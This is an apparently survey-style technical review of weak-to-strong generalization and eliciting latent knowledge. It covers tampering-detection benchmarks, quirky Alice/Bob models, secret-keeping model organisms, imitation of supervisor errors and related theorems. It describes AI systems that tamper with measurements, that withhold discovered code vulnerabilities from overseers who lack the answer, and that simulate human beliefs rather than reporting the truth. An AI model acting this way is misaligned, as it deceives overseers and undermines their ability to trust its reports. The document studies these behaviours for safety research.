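|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | 25,000 | 20% | 8% | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story meet its profit target? | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | 0.92 |
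| Text properties | Does a text meet a given condition? | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description asks? | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | 0.77 |

These datasets combine the difficulties of the two problems. They provide correct answers only for easy cases, as in ELK, and anyone who treats "all measurements positive" as the label will train on systematic errors, as in weak-to-strong training. The diamond dataset has about 2,000 fake positives among its 25,000 examples.

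Several methods beat simple fine-tuning on the diamond programs. One looks for evidence of failed tampering. If some measurements are positive and others negative, someone may have interfered and only partly succeeded. The method trains a probe to tell these inconsistent cases from clean ones, in the hope that the probe will also detect tampering that succeeded completely. This probe did best on the stories as well, and beat the simple baselines on text properties.

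Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the methods came to the best possible result on the diamond programs and the stories. In their detailed results, they write that no method came near a probe trained on correct answers in either case, but in their discussion, they write that some methods almost matched it in both. On function correctness, no method did significantly better than the simple baselines. The team attributed this mainly to the model's poor predictions of the test results, so the methods may have failed because the model lacked the knowledge, not because they couldn't elicit it.

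Predicting the measurements well doesn't prove that the model worked out the true answer in order to do so. Roger and colleagues designed the datasets so that it should, but they knew of no simple test to confirm it. Two of the datasets also lack the strong evidence that a failed attempt at tampering might leave behind. For the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the true answers, so the "true" answers are one model's judgments about fiction.

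The datasets don't contain a deliberate ontology mismatch. People can understand a diamond in a list, a profit target and a correct program, and the language models learned from human text and code. The datasets also don't include a planner. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering in advance, and nothing in the experiment adapted to avoid detection.

In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Greenblatt, Roger and Shlegeris (2023) explain how tampering detection relates to OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalization. In both, a weak supervisor has to train a model that understands the situation better than the supervisor does. In the tampering case, the supervisor has measurements that would settle the question if nothing interfered with them, so the only errors to worry about come from tampering.

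The three expected this special case to be considerably easier than the general one, partly because failed tampering may leave evidence. Measurements may also agree for different reasons, with all of them responding to the diamond in real positives and to the interference in fake ones. A method that reads the model's internal activations might pick up this difference. They acknowledge in the post that they are relying on such structure, and that no method would succeed under worst-case assumptions about how models work inside.

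"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" identifies its main weakness as the lack of a precise definition of measurement tampering that would show whether a given dataset has the right structure. The approach also needs measurements that are good enough when they aren't tampered with. Such measurements exist for whether a diamond is in a vault, but perhaps not for whether a long research plan is sound. Success on these benchmarks would therefore be progress on one important part of ELK, but weaker evidence of progress on questions that nobody knows how to measure.

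### Quirky language models

A standard weak-to-strong student may get a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer. Mallen and colleagues wanted models that give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 yes-or-no datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. These models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob".

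Bob's errors follow simple rules that resemble human mistakes. He says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city, and he accepts a sum only if the first digit of the result is one too high. A model that can answer both correctly and as Bob has the correct answer available in at least some contexts. The set-up tests whether a probe can find that answer when the model is answering as Bob.

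The main experiment goes as follows:

1. **Sort the questions.** For each dataset, the team picks out the easiest quarter and the hardest quarter, using a measure such as the size of the numbers in a sum.
2. **Train a probe on trusted cases.** The probe reads the model's activations on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, and learns to predict the correct answers.
3. **Test it on untrusted cases.** The probe then has to answer hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt, where the model's own output follows Bob's rule.

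Much as in ARC's problem, the training data don't determine what the probe will learn. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe could learn to detect either one, and the two differ only in Bob's contexts.

The best probe recovered 75% of the gap in this test. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The recovered share was 89% when only the name changed and the questions were not limited by difficulty. These percentages resemble PGR but use different baselines, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's.

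The results depended on the layer probed, the wording of the prompts and the dataset. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. For Mistral 7B, one of the larger models, the average over all probing methods fell from 0.63 to 0.41 when the team replaced a single prompt format with a varied mixture. On SciQ, the best overall method recovered only 40% of the gap.

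The team also tried a less ambitious approach, which only flags answers that should not be trusted. They recorded how the probes normally behave on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An owner could use such a warning to reject a plan without learning what was wrong with it.

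Quirky models restore an important feature of ELK, because their outputs can be wrong even though the models still contain the knowledge needed to answer correctly. A probe trained on correct answers could read the truth almost as well in Bob's contexts as in Alice's. But Mallen and colleagues also trained each model to answer the same kind of question correctly whenever it saw "Alice", which probably makes the truth easier to find than it would be in a model never trained to report it. They saw this training as an advantage over the tampering benchmarks, whose models had no such training. It gives more assurance that the knowledge exists, but it also makes that knowledge less latent.

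The probes were also trained on correct labels, so the experiment tests ARC's easy-to-hard problem rather than learning from a weak supervisor's flawed labels. The questions are about capital cities, sums and reviews, and involve no mismatch between the model's concepts and a human's.

### Newer test sets

Several test sets from 2025 and 2026 use models that hide something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, in which a player describes a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from descriptions. This removes one simple form of leakage, where the model repeats a stated answer. The team recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

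*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extends this work to three families of secret-keeping models, including a Taboo family and one whose secret is the user's gender. Its methods, which again combine questioning the models with examining their activations, helped an auditor find the secrets. The models and code are public, so other researchers can use them to compare methods.

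A model trained to keep a secret is harder to question than a standard weak-to-strong student, which has no training in concealment. But a single secret planted by fine-tuning may be easier to find than knowledge spread through everything a model learned in pretraining. ELK doesn't require concealment, since the SmartVault predictor may fail to mention a theft only because nobody has trained it to answer questions truthfully.

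The set-up in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, 2026) more closely resembles a model that knows more than its supervisor. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it. Finke's models look for security vulnerabilities in code. They withhold what they find if they think the overseer doesn't know the answer, and cooperate if they think the overseer does. An overseer who checks only cases with known answers would therefore see nothing wrong.

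Finke also trained the models to resist elicitation and to keep their advantage over the overseer. Keeping the advantage matters because a model that can no longer find an answer is often mistaken for one that is hiding it. The strongest model resisted elicitation much better than earlier ones while keeping the other two properties.

The three properties that Finke set out to create do not include an ontology mismatch, and the other secrets are things that people have words for. A secret word, a user's gender and a flaw in a program may all be hard to get out of a model, but people would understand the answer if they heard it. Success on these test sets would be good evidence that a method can overcome concealment, but much weaker evidence that it can translate from unfamiliar concepts.

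The theoretical paper *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also leaves ontology mismatch to future work. It describes ELK with causal influence diagrams, which show how variables and decisions affect one another, and assumes that the developers and the AI agree on which variables exist. The paper raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to build a test that includes this mismatch. If a question refers to something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be, and an experimenter would have to decide that before scoring answers.

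## Choosing a weak supervisor whose errors can be imitated

Burns and colleagues use "imitation saliency" for how readily a student can represent and copy its supervisor's judgments, including the errors. It concerns what the student knows about its supervisor, whereas pretraining leakage and ontology mismatch concern what the student knows about the task. Of the differences between weak-to-strong experiments and ELK, it is the most directly relevant to the human simulator, because a model can answer as a human would only if it can work out what a human would believe.

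Pretraining on human text makes a model much better at simulating people than at simulating a small model. To predict the next line of a forum argument, a model often has to predict the writer's mistakes, but little in pretraining rewards it for knowing which science questions a particular small model will get wrong. Some of the measured PGR may therefore arise because the supervisor is hard to copy. The OpenAI team listed this problem and pretraining leakage as the two main ways its set-up differs from the real one.

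The experimenter chooses the supervisor, and so has some control over whether the strong model can imitate its errors. The supervisor could be a different kind of model, a person, or a rule designed to produce errors.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues measured copying by agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 85, the student must have repeated at least 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. With naive training, agreement was high on all three kinds of task and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students copied some errors.

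Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, and the difference was clearest on questions that the supervisor got wrong. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit any pattern, and training rewarded the students for matching their supervisors' answers.

One explanation is that the truth becomes easier to learn as models grow. A larger student represents the task better, so it quickly learns the right answers from the weak labels, while the supervisor's mistakes look like exceptions that take extra training to learn. Another explanation is that a small model's mistakes form an unfamiliar pattern, which large models fit badly from a limited number of examples. Burns and colleagues suggested the second explanation, citing earlier work in which models had trouble reproducing other models' predictions even with ample capacity to do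 so.

Which explanation is right matters a lot for ELK. If larger models learn the truth more easily, they should also correct a human supervisor's mistakes. If they copy the weak supervisor's mistakes poorly because those mistakes are unfamiliar, the effect could disappear or even reverse with a human supervisor, since pretraining data are full of human mistakes.

The language tasks can't show whether larger students are poor at copying the supervisor's errors or are pulled towards the truth, because a student that rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is automatically right. Chess is more informative because a model can reject one bad move and play another. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor in chess too, but when the supervisor was very small, accuracy stayed roughly flat as student size increased. This seems to fit poor copying better than a pull towards the truth.

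There is little later evidence. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), agreement under ordinary training was high at every student size, ranging only from 0.90 to 0.87. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong students from three model families overfitted to wrong labels in mathematics, and attributes this to the students' ability to fit data well. This is consistent with the 2023 finding, since a large student can copy fewer errors than a small one and still lose accuracy through those it copies. But the result makes it risky to assume that a student's size protects it from its supervisor's errors.

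The type of supervisor also affects which training methods look useful. The OpenAI team tried stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to stop a model from fitting its labels too closely, and found no significant improvement. They noted that these methods could matter more when the student fits the weak labels well. A method that doesn't help when the supervisor is a small model might therefore still help when the supervisor is a person.

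### Errors the student can and cannot reproduce

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether it matters how easily a student can reproduce its supervisor's errors. They took a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family, recorded its internal representation of each SciQ question as a list of numbers, or features, and trained linear classifiers on these features. A weak supervisor received only the first *k* features, while a student received those and more, so the student could match its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000 for the students.

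These students did not improve much on their supervisors, although they had the information to do so. They agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they were learning the supervisors' errors.

The team then made the errors impossible to predict by taking correct labels and flipping some at random until they were only as accurate as the earlier supervisors. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

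A third version combined both kinds of error. The team added random errors to the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. A student with access to all the features ended up close to the accuracy of the original labels. It had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

This result exposes a weakness in PGR, which is that a student can raise its score by simulating the supervisor more accurately. Suppose a supervisor's considered judgment is right 80% of the time, random slips reduce the accuracy of its labels to 70%, and the ceiling is 90%. A student that perfectly recovers the supervisor's considered judgment scores 80%, for a PGR of 0.5.

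Human labels probably contain a similar mixture of slips and shared misconceptions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model on transcripts of human games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which makes a model pick its most likely move more often, can produce this effect. It should remove blunders that only a few players make, but not mistakes that most players make, because those would still be the most likely moves.

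The classifier experiment may exaggerate copying because a linear classifier is trained from scratch, without the advantage that pretraining gives an ordinary student.

In another experiment, the team created six sets of labels for each of several language datasets. The six sets were equally accurate and differed only in where the errors were. The last column of the table gives a rough human equivalent for each error pattern.

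| Pattern | Which labels are wrong | A labeller who might err this way |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those that a small trained model gets wrong | Someone with limited ability |
| Random | A random selection | Someone careless |
| Longest prompt | Those on the longest questions | Someone who loses track of long texts |
| Shortest prompt | Those on the shortest questions | Someone who rushes short questions |
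| Ceiling unsure | Those on which the ceiling model is least confident | Someone who fails where the task is hard for everyone |
| Ceiling confidently right | Those on which the ceiling model is most confidently correct | Someone who is wrong about what the model knows best |

PGR varied widely between the error patterns, and training also progressed differently. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students began to copy them much sooner than they copied a real small model's errors, as one would expect, since that rule is so easy to learn. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

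A supervisor's accuracy therefore does little to predict what a student will learn from it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for a class of simple students. An experimenter can also raise PGR just by picking a kind of error that the student is unlikely to imitate. Burns and colleagues gave random noise as an example, and warned that it is very unlike the human errors that researchers ultimately need to study.

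In the most extreme test, described earlier, every prompt contained the supervisor's answer. Average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003 with naive training, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the auxiliary confidence loss, it was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average benefit nearly disappeared.

These students were pretrained, but pretraining did not stop them from copying the supervisor once copying took no effort. A human simulator has a harder task, because it has to infer what a person would think instead of reading it in the prompt. A future model supervised by people probably falls somewhere between this test and the standard experiments. Nobody knows where, and PGR differs so much between the two that the standard results alone are not enough for a forecast.

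### Supervisors that share the student's mistakes

A supervisor's errors can also resemble mistakes that the student would make anyway. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure of this resemblance called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

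$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities that the two models give to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For example, two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, then $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and a higher value means more of their mistakes coincide.

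The researchers compared the supervisor and student in this way before weak-to-strong training, then measured how much the student's accuracy rose from its starting level. Across the 12 model pairs and 15 tasks described earlier, students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

Much of that correlation comes from differences in ability. A student that starts out poor at a task tends to differ from its supervisor and has more room to improve. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation fell to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. The researchers also note that they have not shown causation, since nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also making it worse.

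They then sorted the test questions by which models answered them correctly. On questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time. The tasks are yes-or-no questions, so the student gave the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28.1% of the time. These errors are the most relevant to ELK because the same pretrained model answers the questions correctly after training on correct labels.

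In the opposite case, where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. The paper treats this as knowledge passed from supervisor to student, and estimates that a student combining the strengths of both models could reach about 89% accuracy, compared with 86% for the ceiling model. Because following the supervisor makes the student right in these cases, a method that merely discouraged agreement with it could throw away useful information.

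A supervisor's similarity to the student and the imitability of its errors need to be considered separately. A student and its supervisor can make the same mistake because neither has the relevant knowledge, and then the student has no better answer to report. A human simulator instead predicts a person's mistake while the rest of the model has the right answer. CAPA compares the models' own answers, so it detects shared mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well the student could predict its supervisor's mistakes if training rewarded that.

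*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also compares 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions. It groups the models by accuracy and compares each one with models in the same group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it.

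This result is compatible with the 2023 finding that larger students copy fewer errors, because OpenAI's students learned from the labels of much smaller models, while these 130 models had not trained on one another's labels as part of the study. If the trend continues, capable supervisors will increasingly make mistakes that the student shares, leaving fewer errors that weak-to-strong training can correct.

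### Small models and models from the same family

The usual supervisor is a small model because it is convenient. Burns and colleagues point out that the method works with any pair of models and gives quick results because it needs no people. Experimenters can also vary the sizes of the two models to see how results change as the gap between them grows. The supervisor's errors come from a real lack of ability, which makes them more natural than errors produced by an invented rule. The drawback is that these errors have low imitation saliency, which probably makes PGR too optimistic.

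Taking a small supervisor from the student's own family evidently isn't enough to make its errors easy to copy. Models that share an architecture and pretraining data should represent questions in similar ways, and the classifiers with shared features show how strong copying can become when one model's representation contains the other's. But OpenAI's 2023 models shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, and larger students still copied fewer errors.

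If the weak supervisor and the student are related models, they may also have gaps in the same places. PGR can then be low because neither has the relevant knowledge, rather than because elicitation failed. The ceiling score helps identify this problem, since questions that the ceiling model also gets wrong provide little evidence about elicitation. A supervisor from another model family reduces the risk of shared gaps, but its errors are probably even less familiar to the student.

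### Human novices

The most direct solution is to use people who know less than the model. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders label data for the strongest models of the day, to check whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Novices make human mistakes, which a model pretrained on human text may have learned.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes two comparisons with real human labels. One uses the blog-authorship task described earlier, in which prompting a model with human labels did not bring out its full ability. Five annotators judged which of two posts a man wrote, for 48 training pairs and 100 test pairs. They were right 60% of the time on the test pairs, while a model given correct labels reached 80%.

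The annotators were right on only 53.8% of the training pairs, barely better than a coin toss, so the labels may have contained too little information for the model to work out the task. The result may therefore not be a failure to get past human supervision, though it looks like one. The experiment also used prompting instead of fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't report a PGR.

The other comparison used Alpaca, a set of chatbot responses that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each training example had one crowdworker's label, and each test answer was the majority vote of four people. Training on the crowdworkers' labels gave lower accuracy than the paper's method for training without labels. The crowdworkers' labels contain real human errors at a realistic rate. But as with other preference data, a model that simulated the typical rater would do well on the test.

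A better test would use novices who are right well over half the time and whose mistakes follow a pattern, on questions with objective answers. This would cost more than using a small model as the supervisor, and each new task would need new labels. Pretraining leakage would also remain a problem. If schoolchildren label science questions, a student model could outperform them by simulating an adult who knows some science.

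### A strong model acting as a layperson

An experimenter could get many labels cheaply by asking a capable model, rather than people, to answer as a layperson would. But a student from the same model family may be able to represent that role too, which would make the errors in the labels easy to imitate.

The main objection is that models are poor at playing people who know less than they do. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by telling them to solve school mathematics problems as a pupil who struggles with arithmetic. OpenAI's o1 still got 99.0% right, the same as without the role. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy dropped by only 4.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 99.0% to 74.0%, and to 27.0% when the researchers had it revise its answers to fit the role better.

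These numbers show that prompting gives little control over how often a model errs, but they don't measure whether its errors resemble a real pupil's, which the researchers were not trying to test. For a weak supervisor, which questions it gets wrong matters at least as much as how many.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question. The study asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and compared the estimates with results from real test-takers. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched, averaged 0.28. GPT-5 reached 0.34 and GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Telling the models to imagine a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects, although averaging over these prompts raised the mean correlation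 to 0.35.

More recent work finds similar problems. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), the simulated mistakes became less like those of real students as the problems got harder, including for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), the simulated test-takers' pass rates differed systematically from people's, and the test-takers varied too little among themselves. A group of such models would be a poor substitute for human labellers with different misconceptions.

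These findings also cast some doubt on the premise behind imitation saliency, because if models represent human judgment so well, they should be able to say what people find hard. But a model can fail to act on something it represents. Developers train chatbots to give correct answers, which may make them worse at imitating someone who is wrong. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) partly supports this view. It argues that models have trouble "unknowing" facts, but that purely pretrained models reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do. Weak-to-strong students are often purely pretrained models.

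Fine-tuning on thousands of human labels would also give a student far more information about its supervisor than a one-paragraph description of a role. So if a model plays a role poorly when prompted, that is weak evidence that it would copy people poorly after training.

That also suggests a way to build a better supervisor. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner. A simulator that passed this test could label any number of new examples, so the experimenter would pay for human data only once. The experimenter would still need to compare its mistakes on unfamiliar questions with those of real people.

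### Planted biases

The remaining option is to choose the errors deliberately. Examples are the labels that are wrong on the longest prompts and the "Bob" answers in the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues. The experimenter knows which labels are wrong and why, and can vary how common the errors are and how easy the rule behind them is to learn. The experimenter can therefore tell whether a student has learned the rule or merely become less accurate.

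Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, planted misleading features in mathematics problems where the model had to pick the correct solution from a pair. In each pair, they altered one solution by adding punctuation, changing its tense, or stating that a character agreed with it. They chose which solution to alter at random, so the feature was unrelated to which one was correct.

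The researchers tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on an easier task, and none worked reliably. Performance fell most with the most salient features, and the character's agreement was the most salient of the three features tested. This result illustrates, on a small scale, the worry about human simulation, which is that a method will find someone's opinion more easily than the truth. They list human beliefs among the features that could be more salient than truth in real use.

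Their experiment has no weak supervisor, but an experimenter could easily add one by letting the labels follow the character's opinion on some of the problems. The rule behind the errors in such a test would be too simple. Human errors depend on the subject, the wording and what the person knows, so a method that removes a bias towards one character or towards long prompts might not remove them. The experimenter also chooses the rule, so they can make the test as easy or hard as they like.

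Planting errors that people actually make would reduce this problem. The labels could follow a common misconception wherever one exists and otherwise be correct. Pretraining data probably contains both the misconception and its correction, so the student could learn to reproduce either. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) reports that current models are much worse at simulating such errors than at reasoning correctly. But it offers a way to generate them without human examples, by checking that each wrong answer matches the misconception behind it.

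The experimenter could then train one copy of the student on these labels and another on equally accurate labels with random errors. If PGR were much lower with the misconceptions, the student's results with a small model as supervisor would have depended on errors it could not predict, and they would be a poor guide to its results with human supervisors.

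## What the theorems assume about imitation

Any proof that a student can beat its supervisor needs an assumption that rules out the student copying the supervisor's labels. Experiments with human supervisors are rare, so this assumption helps in judging whether the result would carry over to people. If it fails once the student can predict human answers well, the theorem does not rule out a human simulator.

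### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They measure the distance between two functions by the average squared difference between their answers:

$$d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

Let $f^*$ give the correct answers and $w$ the supervisor's answers, and let $F$ be the set of functions that the student could end up with after fine-tuning. The theorem makes three assumptions:

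- **$F$ is convex.** Any weighted average of two functions in $F$ is also in $F$. This is true if fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network.
- **$F$ contains the truth, $f^*$.**
- **Training finds the closest fit.** The student $s$ is the function in $F$ with the smallest distance to $w$.

Under these assumptions,

$$d(s,f^*) \le d(w,f^*) - d(s,w)$$

The last term is the *misfit*, the student's remaining disagreement with its supervisor. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. The proof takes four steps:

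1. Split the supervisor's error into two parts, $f^*-w = (f^*-s)+(s-w)$, and square it. This gives $d(w,f^*) = d(s,f^*) + d(s,w) + 2C$, where $C = \mathbb{E}_x[(f^*-s)(s-w)]$. The inequality follows if $C$ is not negative.
2. Move the student a fraction $t$ of the way towards the truth, to $s_t = s + t(f^*-s)$. Because $F$ is convex and contains both $s$ and $f^*$, it also contains $s_t$.
3. No function in $F$ is closer to $w$ than $s$ is, so $d(s_t,w) \ge d(s,w)$. Expanding the left side gives $t^2 d(s,f^*) + 2tC \ge 0$.
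4. Divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero. What remains is $2C \ge 0$.

A small example shows what the student gains and inherits from its supervisor. Suppose four questions have the correct answers 10, 10, 20 and 20. A restricted student cannot tell the first question from the second, or the third from the fourth, so it must give both questions in a pair the same answer. It fits the supervisor's two answers most closely by giving their average. An unrestricted student can answer each question separately.

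| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Misfit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | | 0 |
| Supervisor | 12 | 8 | 23 | 21 | | 4.5 |
| Restricted student | 10 | 10 | 22 | 22 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Unrestricted student | 12 | 8 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 4.5 |

The restricted student's error is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. The supervisor's mistakes on the first pair are in opposite directions and cancel. On the second pair the supervisor overestimates both answers, and the student inherits the average overestimate of 2.

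The unrestricted student also satisfies all three assumptions, but its set $F$ contains the supervisor's function. The closest fit to $w$ is then $w$ itself, so the misfit is zero and the student gains nothing. In this theorem, the student can improve only because it cannot represent its supervisor's function. A model that can act as a human simulator can represent that function.

Small imperfections in the imitation barely help. If $F$ contains a function within distance $\delta$ of the supervisor, the misfit is at most $\delta$, and the triangle inequality gives

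$$\sqrt{d(s,f^*)} \ge \sqrt{d(w,f^*)} - \sqrt{\delta}$$

In the example, a student that could predict the supervisor with a mean squared error of 0.01 would still have an error of at least 4.09, compared with the supervisor's 4.5.

Charikar and colleagues remark, citing ARC's report, that the supervisors with the largest misfit best elicit what the student already knows. In their experiments on simulated data and molecules, the gain was close to the misfit but did not match it exactly, since real data meet the assumptions only approximately. On one molecular dataset, the students' errors of about 1.1 were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the inequality alone would allow.

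### When the student cannot represent the truth

The misfit guarantees a gain only if $F$ contains the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The student's predictions differed from its supervisor's because the student could not represent the correct answers.

Li and Cai construct a case in which, without correct labels, nobody could tell whether the student did better or worse than its supervisor, even with unlimited unlabeled data. The supervisor gives the same answers in two possible worlds, and the student learns the same function from them, with a misfit of 1, but the correct answers differ between the worlds. The student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other.

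The theorem predicts a gain only if a simple readout of the model's features can express the correct answer but not what a person would say. An ontology mismatch makes this assumption doubtful for ELK, because the reverse might be true.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) relaxes other assumptions. It extends the inequality to classification with cross-entropy loss and replaces the convex set with averages of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows. A student that matches its supervisor exactly still has zero misfit.

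*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticizes these analyses for assuming that the student can represent the truth and for ignoring how the student depends statistically on its teacher. In this paper, the ideal student matches the average of the teachers that could have produced it. That average would contain any misconception that all the teachers share.

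### Errors that neighboring questions correct

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the student's improvement over its supervisor by how the supervisor's errors are distributed among similar questions. Two questions are neighbors if they are similar in some chosen sense, for example if one paraphrases the other. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one question but correctly labels many of its neighbors. A student that treats neighbors alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting the neighbors wrong, so it achieves a lower training loss by answering them all correctly.

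The proof needs two properties:

- **Expansion.** Correctly labeled questions must have enough wrongly labeled neighbors. If the expansion factor $c$ is 0.8, any half of the correctly labeled questions must have neighbors that include more than 40% of the wrongly labeled ones.
- **Robustness.** The student must give the same answer to a question and its neighbors. The simplest version of the theorem requires this for all of a question's neighbors, and a more general version for most of them.

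The theorem treats each correct answer separately, for example all the reviews that are truly negative. Among these, let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate, $e$ the share of labels the student disagrees with, and $\rho$ the share of questions on which it is not robust. Provided that $e$ and $\rho$ are not too large,

$$\text{student error} \le e + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

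Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions and a fully robust student disagrees with 20% of its labels. With no expansion, the bound on the student's error is 40%, the sum of the two rates. With $c = 0.8$, the bound falls to 16%, so the student must be more accurate than its supervisor.

A learnable systematic error can remove the expansion. Someone with a misconception about biology will probably give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. All paraphrases of the question are then mislabeled too, so $c$ is close to zero. A student that copies the misconception also gives neighboring questions the same answer, so the robustness condition does not rule it out. In the SmartVault, a viewer who misses a well-hidden theft would probably also miss slightly altered versions of it.

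The theorem allows any definition of neighbor, so neighbors could be scenes that are close in the predictor's internal representation, where a subtle theft might be close to a clumsy one that people label correctly. A student that treated those two scenes alike would have to report both thefts. But a human simulator groups scenes by how they look to a person, so it would not treat them alike. The proof would then have to assume that training produces a student with the right notion of similarity, which is close to assuming that training produces the direct translator.

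Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, using a simple rule as the supervisor. The rule labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", labeled it negative if "incredible" appeared less often, and left it unlabeled if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. The table gives the student's worst result on the reviews the supervisor labeled, out of five training runs.

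| True label | Measured expansion | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected many mistakes in the class where expansion was high and none overall in the class where it was low. Two classes are too few to establish a trend. Measuring expansion also requires correct labels, so nobody could run this check on questions that people cannot answer.

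The paper also describes a student that only counts words. It could put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and none on any other word. This student would fit every label but do no better than its supervisor. It is a simple example of a human simulator, because the features it needs to imitate its supervisor are directly available to it.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and traces expansion to "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The supervisor labels these examples using the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from the labels. This works only if the labels are mostly right. If people misread the hard pattern even when the easy one is present, the student learns to misread it in the same way.

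### Transferring a latent concept

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) treats a pretrained language model as a mixture of "latent concepts", each with its own rule for turning a question into an answer. Fine-tuning is supposed to make the strong model use one target concept instead of the whole mixture. The weak supervisor answers from the right concept, but imperfectly.

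In one of their examples, the task is to answer questions like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon-7B, answers in a pirate voice but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The strong model should learn to answer in a pirate voice without copying the factual error.
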